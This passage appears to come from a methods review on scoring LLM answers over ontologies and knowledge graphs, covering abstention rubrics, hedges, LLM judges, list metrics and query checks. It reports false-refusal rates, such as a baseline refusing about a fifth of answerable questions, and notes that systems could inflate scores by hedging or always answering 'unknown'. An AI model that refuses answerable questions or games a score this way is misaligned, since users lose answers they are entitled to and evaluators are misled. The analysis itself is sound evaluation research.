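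*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses two rubrics. The one for answerable questions has the labels correct, incorrect and not attempted. An uncertain response still counts as correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. The rubric for unanswerable questions covers only whether the response abstains, and expressions of high uncertainty and requests for clarification count as abstentions.

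A model could therefore raise its score by adding doubt to every answer. "Mozzarella and tomato, but I'm not sure" is correct for an answerable question, and "Nine euros, but I'm not sure" may pass as an abstention on an unanswerable one. The abstention rubric is also inconsistent on this point, since a later passage about searching excludes responses that express uncertainty but still give an answer.

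To check the judge, GPT-4o-mini, the researchers had a person label 100 responses to unanswerable questions. The judge and the person agreed on 84. Of the other 16, the judge alone labeled 10 as abstentions and the person alone labeled six, so the judge counted four more abstentions overall. Three language models had agreed with one another more often, on an average of 92.3% of abstention verdicts, but agreement between such judges may partly reflect shared leniency.

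Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report better agreement with people in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, where their abstention judge matched human annotators' labels on 96.3% of 300 responses. The annotators' guidelines followed the judge's rubric, which would raise agreement. The judge's prompt also included the correct abstention label for the question, so the judge could label an ambiguous response according to what the model should have done instead of what it did.

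Many of their questions omit a necessary premise. In one, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the model must say how many slices are left without being told how many there were. A response that begins "Assuming 12 slices" and concludes that three are left counts as an answer under their guidelines, because the model supplied the missing fact.

A judge must also distinguish between recognising a gap in the information and abstaining. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, before they trained it, recognised that something was missing in 52.9% of the questions with insufficient information but abstained on only 21.1%. A judge that counted every recognised gap as an abstention would have more than doubled the reported abstention rate.

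Material outside the response can also affect a judge's score. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade the same 100 answers twice, once with the record of a final checking step that had left the answers unchanged, and once without it. Ninety-five answers received the same correctness score both times, and the other five scored higher with the record. A judge that compares systems should therefore be given the same kinds of material for each.

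### Experts

Experts can grade answers using the same question, reference answer and rubric as a language model, and they can notice errors that nobody anticipated. But they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree.

Khoeurn and colleagues had six professional reviewers score pairs of answers from two systems, without telling them which system wrote which answer. On a correctness scale of 0 to 2, two reviewers gave the same answer the same score only 50.8% of the time. Four reviewers favoured one system on correctness, and two favoured the other. The language-model judge agreed with a reviewer 65.6% of the time. This means that a single expert's scores are an unreliable standard for evaluating the judge, though it doesn't prove that the judge was more accurate.

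Experts can also misread a rubric. One reviewer took the question about refusals to mean "would a refusal be appropriate?" instead of "did this answer refuse?" The researchers clarified the instruction, and the reviewer re-rated the ten unanswerable questions. The difference in correctness between the systems then fell from 0.142 to 0.117, and its 95% interval, which had barely excluded zero, now included it.

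### Hedging and refusing in MARO

MARO answers questions from 245 Korean regional policy reports. It searches the text and a knowledge graph, which a language model built using an ontology of 26 classes and 15 relations. A sequence of five language-model components plans the search, retrieves passages and drafts answers, chooses among the drafts, writes a final answer with citations, and checks it.

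Khoeurn and colleagues compared it with a simple system that searches once and answers once. The simple system's prompt gave it a fixed sentence, "this cannot be confirmed in the retrieved material", to use when the passages lacked the answer. In the main experiment, both systems used the language model Qwen3-14B and received 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions in each of three runs.

A program sorted the responses into refusals, hedges and answers. A response with the phrase "cannot be confirmed" counted as a refusal if it was shorter than 400 characters and a hedge if it was longer. A response with one of seven other phrases, such as "cannot be found", also counted as a hedge. All other responses counted as answers.

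| System and run | Unanswerable: refused | Hedged | Answered | Answerable: refused | Hedged | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARO, run 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 89 |
| MARO, run 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| MARO, run 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 89 |
| Simple system, run 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 72 |
| Simple system, run 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 71 |
| Simple system, run 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 72 |

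One unanswerable question was how much the city of Cheongju budgeted for its on-demand bus service in 2024. MARO answered that the figure was not in the material, then described the city's subsidies for ordinary buses in 2019 and 2020. Khoeurn and colleagues argue that related figures like these can mislead a policy reader as much as a confident wrong answer. A reader who knows the subject might find them useful.

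MARO abstained on nine of the ten unanswerable questions in the first run if a hedge counts as an abstention, and on none if a hedge counts as an answer. Under decision-only scoring, its accuracy over all 100 questions would be 98% in the first case and 90% in the second. The simple system never hedged, so its accuracy would be 82% either way.

The reviewers gave 80 verdicts on whether the systems' 20 responses to the unanswerable questions in run 1 were refusals. The language-model judge matched 45 of these verdicts (56%), and the keyword rule matched 67 (84%).

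The rule had an advantage because the simple system's prompt supplied the phrase that the rule searches for. In that run, the rule classified all ten of the simple system's responses as refusals and none of MARO's. It might do much worse on a system that refuses in less predictable words. The comparison also tested only whether the rule separated refusals from all other responses. Nobody checked by hand whether it distinguished hedges from answers.

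#### Why the simple system refused too often

The simple system refused about a fifth of the answerable questions (18 or 19 per run). In 8 or 9 of each run's false refusals, it had retrieved at least one of the passages marked as evidence in the benchmark. Khoeurn and colleagues attribute those refusals to the strict instruction and the rest to failed retrieval.

The instruction may be less responsible for the false refusals. Many of the questions need two or more facts, and the system had retrieved all the marked passages in only one false refusal per run. That question asked about commuting times, and the system refused it every time, while MARO gave the figures. In the other cases, the retrieved text may have held only part of the answer, so refusing to give a complete one could have been correct given that text. But unmarked passages in the same reports may have supplied the rest.

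#### Which questions to score

A system could earn full marks on the 0-to-2 correctness scale by refusing to answer an unanswerable question. Adding the ten unanswerable questions therefore helped the simple system and reversed two comparisons. The table shows the average lead of three systems over the simple system across the three runs. The two reduced versions of MARO leave out the planning, selection and checking.

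| System | Lead on 90 answerable questions | Lead on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MARO | +0.141 | +0.060 |
| Reduced version, text search | +0.100 | −0.037 |
| Reduced version, text search and graph | +0.093 | −0.010 |

Only MARO's lead on the answerable questions had a 95% interval that excluded zero. The reversals show that the order changes easily, but they don't establish that either order is correct. MARO's overall lead also became a deficit of 0.010 when the judge saw only the answers and standard reference material, and a deficit of 0.118 when both systems used a different language model, EXAONE 4.0.

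MARO's advantage in *completeness*, the share of required points that an answer covers, was more stable. It appeared in every analysis, and the reviewers saw it too. But the reduced versions had about the same advantage over the simple system, and MARO needed at least 3.4 times as many language model calls as the simple system. The evidence supports the claim that MARO's answers are more complete than the simple system's, but not that they are more often correct.

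### A rule for hedges, partial answers and clarifying questions

A judge can label most unclear responses by checking whether the response offers an answer to the question as asked. Expressions of doubt don't affect the label. If the response offers an answer, the judge scores it like any other answer. If it offers none and says that the answer is missing, the judge marks it as withheld.

| Question | Response | Label |
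|---|---|---|
| Price | "The ontology doesn't give a price, but a Margherita usually costs about nine euros" | Unanswerable and answered |
| Price | "The ontology doesn't give a price. The toppings are mozzarella and tomato" | Unanswerable and withheld, with related facts |
| Price | "The ontology has no prices. Do you have a menu?" | Unanswerable and withheld |
| Price | "Which size would you like?" | No credit, counted separately |
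| Toppings | "Mozzarella and tomato, I think" | Answerable and right |
| Toppings | "Mozzarella" | Answerable and wrong, if the answer must be complete |
| Toppings | "Which size would you like?" | Answerable and withheld |

A hedge is a response that admits the context lacks the answer but adds facts about something else, as MARO's did about the buses. The judge counts it as withheld, flags it, and checks the added facts separately, because they may be false even when the abstention is right. Publishing the number of flagged responses lets readers recalculate the score with hedges counted as answers. This stricter scoring is the better default where someone might act on an added figure, such as a budget or a dose.

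*Assumptions.* An answer that depends on a fact the model made up, such as the 12 slices, still counts as an answer. A response that states that the number is missing and works through 12 only as an example gives no definite answer, so it counts as a flagged abstention.

To score partial answers, the scorer should list the required points before seeing any responses. The scorer can then either use all-or-nothing scoring, which marks an answer wrong if it omits any point, or give credit for each point included. If the context covers only part of a question, each part still needs its own label.

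A clarifying question gives no answer, so it counts as a false refusal when the original question was clear and answerable. If the original question was unanswerable, a clarifying question earns credit only if it tells the user what the context lacks. "Which size would you like?" earns no credit if it wrongly implies that the ontology lists a price for each size. Liang and colleagues judge the explanation of what is missing separately. In training, their model earned 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. An evaluator can likewise record the abstention and the quality of the explanation as two results.

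Any judge applying the rule is worth testing first on responses that people have already labelled, without revealing which questions are answerable. The sample should contain plenty of hedged responses, because if it is mostly plain answers and plain refusals, agreement with the human labels will be high even if the judge handles the difficult cases badly.

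## Scoring answers that are lists of entities or claims

The correct answer to "Which pizzas have both onion and pepper?" is a set, so a response can be partly right. If a scorer marks the whole response right or wrong, a system that misses one pizza out of four gets the same zero as one that names four wrong pizzas. Scoring each item separately distinguishes the two.

### Counting item by item

Suppose an ontology of 20 pizzas implies that four have both toppings: the Contadina, the Ortolana, the Rustica and the Diavola. A system answers "the Contadina, the Ortolana and the Margherita".

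| Count | Items | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Listed and correct (TP) | Contadina, Ortolana | 2 |
| Listed and incorrect (FP) | Margherita | 1 |
| Missed (FN) | Rustica, Diavola | 2 |

The textbook formulas work unchanged:

- Precision = 2/3 = 66.7%
- Recall = 2/4 = 50%
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4/7 = 57.1%

The scorer counts each wrongly listed pizza as a false positive and each missed pizza as a false negative. No pizza can be both, so the scorer no longer has to choose which kind of error to count.

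An item is correct if the ontology entails that it belongs on the list, so listing a pizza is an error if the ontology leaves its membership undecided. Adding "these are the only ones" needs separate support, because it claims that none of the undecided pizzas belong on the list.

To score several questions together, the scorer can pool all the items or average each question's score. Suppose one question has 20 correct items and another has one, and a system finds all 20 but misses the one. Pooled recall is 20/21, or 95.2%, but the average of the two recalls is 50%. Pooling gives long lists more weight, so a paper should state which method it used.

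### The missing true negatives

True negatives are the items that the system correctly left out. There are 15 among the 20 pizzas, and adding the 2 true positives gives an accuracy of 17/20, or 85%. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is 1/16, or 6.3%.

But the ontology might also have classes for toppings and bases, 100 classes in all. If every class is a candidate, there are 95 true negatives. Accuracy rises to 97% and the false positive rate falls to 1%, although the response is the same. An empty list would score 96% accuracy, because it would correctly leave out 96 classes and miss only four.

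The question doesn't specify how many candidates an answer could include, so true negatives can't be counted. Precision, recall and F1 can still be computed because they don't use true negatives. To report a false positive rate, a scorer has to define the set of candidates first and publish its size.

### Eight ways to choose entities for a chatbot

Peixoto and colleagues counted items this way to evaluate the program that selects ontology entities for a Brazilian payment company's chatbot, although the lists they scored were material for the prompt rather than answers.

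The company supplied 60 conversations in which its chatbot had failed. The researchers dropped 15 that had no explanation of the error, 10 that needed knowledge from several domains, and some near duplicates. For each remaining conversation, company experts agreed on an ideal response and the entities it should draw on. The researchers then built an ontology of 101 classes and 258 associations to cover these conversations.

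In one conversation, a customer had sent money to an unknown person through Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. The customer wanted to see that person's Pix key, an identifier such as a phone number or email address. The chatbot refused for security reasons. According to the experts' answer, the customer could find the key in the app's transaction records.

A matching program found the entities "Pix" and "Pix Key" in the conversation. Eight methods then each expanded such a starting set in a different way:

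- *Shortest paths* adds the entities on the shortest path between each pair of starting entities.
- *Path neighbours* also adds everything linked to those paths.
- *Entity neighbours* adds everything linked to the starting entities.
- Two "double dive" methods take the path-neighbour and entity-neighbour steps one link further.
- A combined method adds the shortest paths and then the neighbours.
- *Expert sets* uses nine groups of entities that experts drew up for typical problems, and adds every group that contains all the starting entities.
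- *Deep Semantics* follows rules for each type of entity. For an event, for example, it adds the participants and any earlier events on which it depends. It repeats this until it finds nothing new.

ChatGPT 4.0 answered each conversation 30 times with each method's selected entities in the prompt. Experts judged whether each response matched the ideal one, without knowing which method had selected the entities. In the table below, *Completeness* refers to the selected entities and the last column to the responses.

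| Method | Entities added | Completeness | Excessive Information Score | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.7 | 12% | 1.0% | 12% |
| Path neighbours | 4.0 | 21% | 6.7% | 34% |
| Entity neighbours | 7.2 | 30% | 21.7% | 36% |
| Path neighbours, double | 9.0 | 28% | 23.7% | 26% |
| Entity neighbours, double | 20.0 | 60% | 91.7% | 31% |
| Paths and neighbours | 6.8 | 28% | 14.8% | 22% |
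| Expert sets | 17.0 | not scored | not scored | 62% |
| Deep Semantics | 6.6 | 46% | 8.1% | 81% |

The paper reports 20% correct responses for shortest paths, but its results for the individual conversations average 12%. It also reports 13 conversations and 3,120 responses, but its results list only 12 conversations, which would make 2,880 responses. The averages are over those 12, and the paper doesn't explain why the thirteenth is missing.

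Peixoto and colleagues describe completeness as the percentage of extracted entities that belong to the ideal set, which would be precision, but their published figures appear to be recall. In one conversation, a method extracted two entities and scored 40%. Precision for two entities can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, while recall is 40% if the method found two of five ideal entities.

#### Correct responses from incomplete lists

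Deep Semantics supplied less than half of the ideal entities on average, but 81% of the responses were correct. In one conversation, it scored 20% for completeness and 93% for correctness. In another, the double entity-neighbour method supplied every ideal entity but produced no correct responses.

Recall gives every item the same weight, but a response may depend on only one or two of them. In the Pix conversation, the customer mainly needs to know that the app records the transaction. A language model can also work out some missing links itself, and extra material can distract it. Measuring how complete the context is is therefore a poor substitute for checking the responses.

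The comparison between methods looks more certain from the averages than it is. Deep Semantics beat the expert sets in seven of the 12 conversations and lost in five. Most of its average lead came from three conversations in which the expert sets produced correct responses at most 10% of the time. Treating the 12 conversations as a random sample gives a 95% interval for the average lead of about −8 to +49 percentage points.

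The results also include an unexplained gap between methods. In one conversation, four methods added no entities, so their prompts should have been identical, but their responses were correct 0%, 0%, 80% and 90% of the time. Chance can't plausibly produce such a gap in 30 runs, so either the tables contain errors or the prompts differed in some other way.

The researchers also built the ontology around the ideal responses to these same conversations. The 81% measures how well the method uses an ontology known to contain the relevant material, and it may not carry over to new questions.

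### A false positive rate above 100%

Peixoto and colleagues called their measure of surplus entities the "False Positive Rate" in the first version they submitted to the *Semantic Web Journal*. One reviewer, Christophe Cruz, objected that some of its values exceeded 100%, which is impossible under the standard definition. The revision, which was still under review in July 2026, uses an "Excessive Information Score" instead.

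The new score starts by dividing the number of surplus entities by the number of ideal ones. This ratio can exceed 100%, so the first version may well have reported it under the wrong name.

Suppose the ideal set has four entities and a method extracts ten, of which three are ideal. There are then seven surplus entities and one missed one. With the ontology's 101 classes as candidates, the usual measures give very different impressions of the same list:

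| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus over ideal | 7 / 4 | 175% |
| False positive rate | 7 / (101 − 4) | 7.2% |
| Precision | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| Recall | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| Accuracy | (3 + 90) / 101 | 92.1% |

In an ontology of 1,001 classes, the false positive rate would be only 0.7%. Precision is the easiest measure to interpret here. It would still be 30%, meaning that seven in ten of the entities in the prompt were unnecessary.

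The second step rescales the ratio across the methods compared. In each conversation, the method with the least surplus gets 0% and the one with the most gets 100%. Let s be a method's surplus and n the size of the ideal set. The score is then

(s/n − s_min/n) / (s_max/n − s_min/n) = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min).

Every method in a conversation has the same ideal set, so the set's size, n, cancels in the rescaled score. Peixoto and colleagues describe the score as highly sensitive to n, which is true of the first ratio but not of the rescaled score.

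A method's rescaled score also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In one conversation, the published figures imply that Deep Semantics had two surplus entities, the double entity-neighbour method had eight, and the rest had none. Deep Semantics therefore scored 2/8, or 25%. Without the double entity-neighbour method in the comparison, it would have scored 100%, the worst possible score, for the same two entities.

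A method that adds no entities has no surplus, so it gets a perfect score of 0%. This explains the low average for shortest paths, which added no entities in seven of the 12 conversations. Scoring each method by precision and recall would have avoided both problems.

Even those measures need a clear rule about which items count. In the Pix conversation, Deep Semantics collected 11 entities beyond the two it started from, but the results include only four, apparently leaving out seven that it reached by moving from a class to more general ones, such as from "Pix" to "Payment Event". If those seven take up space in the prompt, a measure of surplus information should include them.

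### Entities and nouns in chemical engineering

In *Integrating Ontologies with Large Language Models for Enhanced Control Systems*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied per-item counting to the text of the answers. They trained T5, a small language model, on questions about a US Food and Drug Administration manual for inspectors. The model's answers were supposed to use entities from COPE, an ontology of process equipment.

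Write E* for the set of ontology entities that an answer should mention and Ê for the set that it does mention. The bars give the number of members in a set, and ∩ means the members that two sets share:

- Ontology precision = |Ê ∩ E*| / |Ê|
- Ontology recall = |Ê ∩ E*| / |E*|
- Citation coverage = the share of answers in which |Ê| is at least 1

These formulas need no true negatives. The results below are for 36,817 test questions. The middle column comes from Su (2026), a later version of the study in *Bridging Symbolic and Neural Reasoning*. That version added a system that retrieved passages from the manual.

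| Measure | Plain training | Retrieved passages | Training with ontology labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology precision | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Ontology recall | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Citation coverage | 0.06 | not given | 0.22 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.91 | not given | 0.70 |

Training with ontology labels clearly helped, but the model in the last column had an advantage because each question came with the relevant ontology label and each training answer ended by citing an ontology class. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying the label into the answer. Copying the label is useful if the aim is traceable answers, but it doesn't show that the model reasons better about the ontology.

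#### What the hallucination rate misses

Su and colleagues describe the hallucination rate as the proportion of outputs that contain terms missing from the ontology or inconsistent with it. Their formula calculates something else:

Hallucination rate = 1 − (1/N) Σ |N_O(ŷᵢ)| / |N(ŷᵢ)|

Here N is the number of answers, N(ŷᵢ) is the set of nouns in answer i, and N_O(ŷᵢ) is the set of those that match something in the ontology. The formula finds the share of unmatched nouns in each answer and averages the shares. If every answer had ten nouns, one of them unmatched, the rate would be 10% by the formula but 100% by the description.

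Neither version checks whether an answer is true. Suppose the pizza ontology also has a class for ham, though not as a topping of the Margherita, and the question asks for the Margherita's toppings:

| Response | Nouns matched | Hallucination rate | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mozzarella and tomato" | 2 of 2 | 0% | Right |
| "Mozzarella and ham" | 2 of 2 | 0% | Wrong |
| "A Margherita has no mozzarella" | 2 of 2 | 0% | Wrong |
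| "Mozzarella and tomato, according to the menu" | 2 of 3 | 33% | Right |
| "The ontology doesn't say" | 0 of 1 | 100% | False refusal |
| "I don't know" | 0 of 0 | Undefined | False refusal |

The measure misses false claims that use only the ontology's words, and it penalises ordinary words that the ontology doesn't need. It is especially unsuitable for abstentions, which can get the worst possible score without asserting anything about pizza. A rate of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the answers, or of their claims, were false. The measure does show how closely a model keeps to the ontology's vocabulary, so "vocabulary mismatch" would be a better name.

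The ham would lower ontology precision because it isn't in the expected set. But the false sentence "A Margherita has neither mozzarella nor tomato" would score 100% on both ontology precision and recall for toppings, because it mentions both expected toppings and no others.

#### Counting claims

Counting claims instead of names fixes this. A claim can be a triple, such as (Margherita, has topping, mozzarella), and the scorer checks whether the ontology entails it. "Mozzarella and ham" contains one correct claim and one incorrect one, while the sentence with "neither" contains two incorrect claims and misses both correct ones.

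Counting claims requires a rule for splitting sentences into them. "A Margherita has mozzarella and tomato" could be one claim or two, and the choice affects how much a single mistake lowers the score. The scorer should apply the same rule to the reference answer and the response.

Padding can also inflate the score. The answer "mozzarella and ham" has a precision of 1/2. If the system adds that a Margherita is a pizza and that mozzarella is a cheese, precision rises to 3/4, although the answer to the question is no better. One solution is to count only claims that answer the question in the main score and check the others for truth separately.

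### Empty lists

If an answer mentions no ontology entities, its ontology precision is 0/0, and the way such answers are handled affects the average. In the chemical engineering results with ontology labels, only 22% of the answers mentioned an entity, according to the coverage formula. If the other 78% had counted as zero, average precision could not have exceeded 0.22. The published figure is 0.38, so the calculation must have pooled the items, left out the empty answers, or used a different definition of a mention.

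An empty list can also be the right answer. Take the question "Which pizzas have pineapple?" and three possible ontologies. One implies that the Hawaiian has it, another implies that no pizza does, and the third neither states nor implies anything about pineapple. Each response then belongs to one of the five outcomes:

| Ontology | "None" | "The ontology doesn't say" | "The Hawaiian" |
|---|---|---|---|
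| The Hawaiian has pineapple | Answerable and wrong | Answerable and withheld | Answerable and right |
| No pizza has pineapple | Answerable and right | Answerable and withheld | Answerable and wrong |
| Silent about pineapple | Unanswerable and answered | Unanswerable and withheld | Unanswerable and answered |

Outside a closed world, "none" needs an axiom or a statement of completeness behind it, because it is a claim about every pizza.

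Item counts can't distinguish an answer of "none" from an abstention. If there is one correct item, both responses have no true positives, no false positives and one false negative. If the correct set is empty, all three counts are zero for both. An empty list in a program's output could also mean either, as could a database query that returns no rows. The instructions should therefore give the model two distinct responses, such as "none" and "unknown".

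When the ontology establishes that the correct set is empty, "none" should get full marks and a list with any items should get zero. The formulas don't give these scores, because recall is 0/0 in both cases. An abstention should also get zero, because it is a false refusal.

The convention for scoring a correct "none" can noticeably change an average. Suppose a test has 100 list questions, of which 20 have an empty correct set. A system correctly answers "none" to those 20 and averages 60% F1 on the other 80. Its overall average is 68% if each correct "none" scores 100%, 48% if each scores zero, and 60% if the scorer leaves those questions out. Pooled item counts leave them out because a correct "none" adds nothing to any count.

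Questions that the context doesn't answer should be left out of this average, because they have no correct list, not even an empty one. The scorer should report abstentions and unsupported answers on these questions separately. Otherwise, a system that returns an empty list whenever its search fails would get full marks on them for claiming that there are no matching items.

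## Systems that query the ontology or check answers against it

When a model writes a database query instead of reading the ontology directly, an empty list can mean that nothing matches or that the query is faulty. A faulty query can also return a list of wrong items, which looks like a correct result. Some systems therefore use the ontology again to check the query. This check also makes errors, and scoring it requires another definition of "positive".

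### Checking a query before running it

Allemang and Sequeda (2024) describe such a check in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*. In their example, a user of an insurance database asks for all the policies that an agent sold. The language model has the ontology in its prompt and writes a SPARQL query with two conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ?agent :soldByAgent ?policy | The relation *soldByAgent* leads from the agent to the policy |
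| ?agent rdf:type :Agent | The agent belongs to the class Agent |

The ontology gives each relation a *domain*, the class it leads from, and a *range*, the class it leads to. The domain of *soldByAgent* is Policy and its range is Agent, because an agent sells a policy and not the other way round. The query has the relation backwards. The system deals with it in five steps:

1. A program takes the conditions out of the query and replaces the variables with placeholders, so that they look like ordinary facts.
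2. It looks up the domain of *soldByAgent* and finds Policy.
3. It sees that the query puts an Agent there, and looks for an axiom that makes every agent a policy. There is none, so the query breaks the domain rule.
4. The language model receives the query with a sentence explaining the mismatch, and rewrites it.
5. The program checks the new query. If it passes, the database runs it. After three failed repairs, the system returns "unknown".

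Without the check, the database would probably have found no agents sold by policies and returned an empty list. The repair prompt doesn't repeat the user's question, so a rewritten query can satisfy the check and still answer a different question.

The domain rule is stricter than OWL. In OWL, a reasoner uses a domain axiom to infer new facts, so given an agent with a *soldByAgent* link, it would conclude that the agent is also a policy. That is a contradiction only if another axiom says that nothing is both. Allemang and Sequeda's program treats classes as disjoint unless the ontology makes one a subclass of the other, and they acknowledge that the open-world assumption doesn't guarantee this. If *hasTopping* has the domain Pizza, for example, the program would reject a sensible query for the toppings of vegetarian dishes, because not every vegetarian dish is a pizza.

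### Does the 8% belong to the 72%?

The check was meant to improve on an earlier result. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance database. In one condition, GPT-4 saw the database's table definitions and wrote SQL, the standard language for such databases. In the other, it saw an ontology of the same data and wrote SPARQL. An answer was right if the query returned the same result as an expert's query.

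| Set-up | Right | "Unknown" | Wrong or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL on the database | 16.7% | none | 83.3% |
| SPARQL on the knowledge graph | 54.2% | none | 45.8% |
| SPARQL with checks and repair | 72.6% | 8.0% | 19.4% |

The later paper's 8% of unknown results is separate from its 72% accuracy, since the three figures in the last row of the results table add up to 100%. The abstract is ambiguous, giving the accuracy as "72% including an additional 8%" of unknown results. Excluding the unknowns, the system was right on 78.9% of attempts (72.6 of every 92).

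All 43 questions appear to be answerable, since each has an expert's reference query and Sequeda and colleagues list unanswerable questions as a possible addition to the benchmark. Every "unknown" is therefore a false refusal. Many of these refusals were probably still useful, because a query that fails the check three times is likely to be wrong. But Allemang and Sequeda also add accuracy and unknowns together to report a combined 80.6%, and a system that always said "unknown" would score 100% on that measure.

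"Unknown" means the model failed to write a query that fits the ontology, so the 8% does not show that the system can detect missing information either. If the data lack an agent's name, a well-formed query for it passes the check and returns nothing.

The check may also have rejected some correct answers. In the earlier study, which had no check, the same prompt gave correct answers 54.2% of the time. In this paper, only 42.9% of attempts gave a correct answer that passed the check the first time. If the two runs are comparable, the check initially rejected about a fifth of the correct answers, but GPT-4 may have changed between the runs. Both papers come from data.world, which sells a product based on this approach.

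In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) reran 11 of the benchmark's questions with newer models. They work for dbt Labs, which sells a *semantic layer*, a set of predefined business measures. The model chooses from these measures, and a program writes the SQL. Judging by the reported percentages, this layer covered eight of the questions. The other three required linking more tables than it could handle.

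| Method and model | Eight questions covered | Three not covered | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, GPT-4 (2023) | 26.9% | 48.3% | 32.7% |
| SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | 51.2% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Semantic layer, either 2026 model | 100% | 0% | 72.7% |

Direct SQL had improved a great deal by early 2026, so the 16.7% does not show how well current models perform. According to Ganz and Perigaud, the semantic layer scored 0% because it returned error messages, not wrong answers. These are correct abstentions if the context is the semantic layer, but false refusals if it is the database. The same distinction applies when a retrieval program misses an answer. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) explains that the SQL scores on the same three questions reflect whether the query was right, not whether the model properly refused.

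Adding three tables to the layer extended its coverage to all 11 questions. It then scored 98% and 100% with the two models, against 90% and 84% for direct SQL on the same improved data. Ganz and Perigaud conclude that the layer never silently returns wrong data. This is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 87% on the covered questions, and they don't say whether its failures were error messages or wrong figures.

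### Why an empty result is ambiguous

In *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text*, Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne (2026) had language models build ontologies from life insurance contracts and then query them. One ontology recorded a payment of $50,000 to a beneficiary. When asked for the amount, the model wrote a query with the relation *hasAmount*, but the ontology used the name *hasMonetaryAmount*. SPARQL returns no rows for an unfamiliar name, rather than an error, so the result was the same as if the ontology held no amount. After feedback, the model corrected the name and got the $50,000.

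A wrong name is one of several causes, and they call for different responses:

| Why no rows came back | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | The ontology has no prices | "The ontology doesn't say" |
| The query has a wrong name | It asks for *hasCost*, but the data use *hasPrice* | The price |
| The query has a relation backwards | It looks for toppings that have a Margherita on them | The toppings |
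| The database doesn't draw inferences | It looks for pizzas recorded as cheesy, and the Margherita is cheesy only by inference | The Margherita |
| The ontology rules out any match | It looks for olives on a Margherita, which the axioms exclude | "None" |

Missing facts and faulty queries are both common. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) traces half of the verified errors in a small sample to empty results caused by gaps in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. One query found the right novel, *Writers & Lovers*, but Wikidata didn't list its publisher. *KGVoyager* (2026) analyzes 156 cases in which a model failed a question on all three attempts. It attributes 29 of them to a wrong entity, class or relation. In another 20, the model had the right terms but a wrong direction, condition or path.

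A model that receives an empty result may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SilentProbe*, using commercial web services instead of ontologies. One service returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" but none for "vice_president", and gave no error message. In 94 test runs that ended with such an empty result, the models told the user that nothing existed in 41% and invented a figure in 12%. They tried another value in only 11 runs, and none of those attempts succeeded.

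Listing the accepted values in the service's formal description solved the problem. For one field whose description had given only an example, failures fell from 88 of 88 calls to none of 89. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose platform they used for the tests, but the remedy is easy to apply to ontology queries. A system can give the model the ontology's exact names and reject any others before running the query.

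Checking that names exist in the ontology doesn't show whether the graph contains the fact. *User First Intelligence* (2026) therefore reports one rate for what the ontology can express and another for how completely the data fill it. In its example, the ontology had the vocabulary for four of five questions, and for those four the graph returned an answer for 70.4% of the subjects on average.

Software that processes the results also has to distinguish missing values from zeros. Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) did this in *OntoKG-EQ* with waiting-time statistics for 533 health-care providers in England. Of these, 91 met a 92% threshold, 441 did not, and one had no data. Counting the missing value as zero would have added that provider to the failures.

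The label "unanswerable" should come from a reasoner or a checked reference query, never from the system's own empty result. Even then, the answer key can be inconsistent. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test on long documents, reports that the original key marked 14 "how many" questions about absent things as "0" and 56 others as "not answerable", including some nearly identical in form to the 14.

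Talukder and colleagues found that their language-model judge sometimes gave partial credit for empty results, so they rescored all empty results as zero. This suits their aim of measuring how much of each contract could be retrieved from the ontology. The same rule would be unfair to a system that answers from the finished ontology, because an empty result is correct when the fact was never added.

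### When the check is what gets scored

A query can run and return rows but still be wrong. *Enabling Knowledge Graph Understanding at Scale with the EXplore Your Graphs ENgine* (2026) reports a setting in which 99.4% of DeepSeek-V3.1's queries ran but none gave the right result. An ontology check is meant to catch such errors, and *What Does an Ontology Catch?* measures how well it does.

The positive class here is a flagged answer, so the labels are:

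| | Check flags the answer | Check doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answer** | Caught (true positive) | Missed (false negative) |
| **Correct answer** | False alarm (false positive) | Correctly passed (true negative) |

The *catch rate*, or recall, is the share of wrong answers that the check flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that it flags. An unsupported answer counts as a false positive for the system that gave it, but as a true positive for a check that flags it.

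The paper illustrates the labels with an invented ontology in which only people have birth dates and no city is a person. A model asked when Dublin was founded queries Dublin's birth date, and the check catches the error. A model asked for Dublin's population writes a correct query, but the check raises a false alarm because the ontology doesn't declare the relation *population*. A model asked who founded Dublin looks up people born there, and the check misses the error because every class fits.

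The main experiment used part of UniProt, a public database of proteins. Seven language models answered 210 questions three times each, and 3,383 of the 4,410 attempts contained a query that the program could check. About 524 of these answers were wrong (15.5%). The researchers compared checks based on several kinds of ontology:

- The *curated* ontology is the one that UniProt's experts publish.
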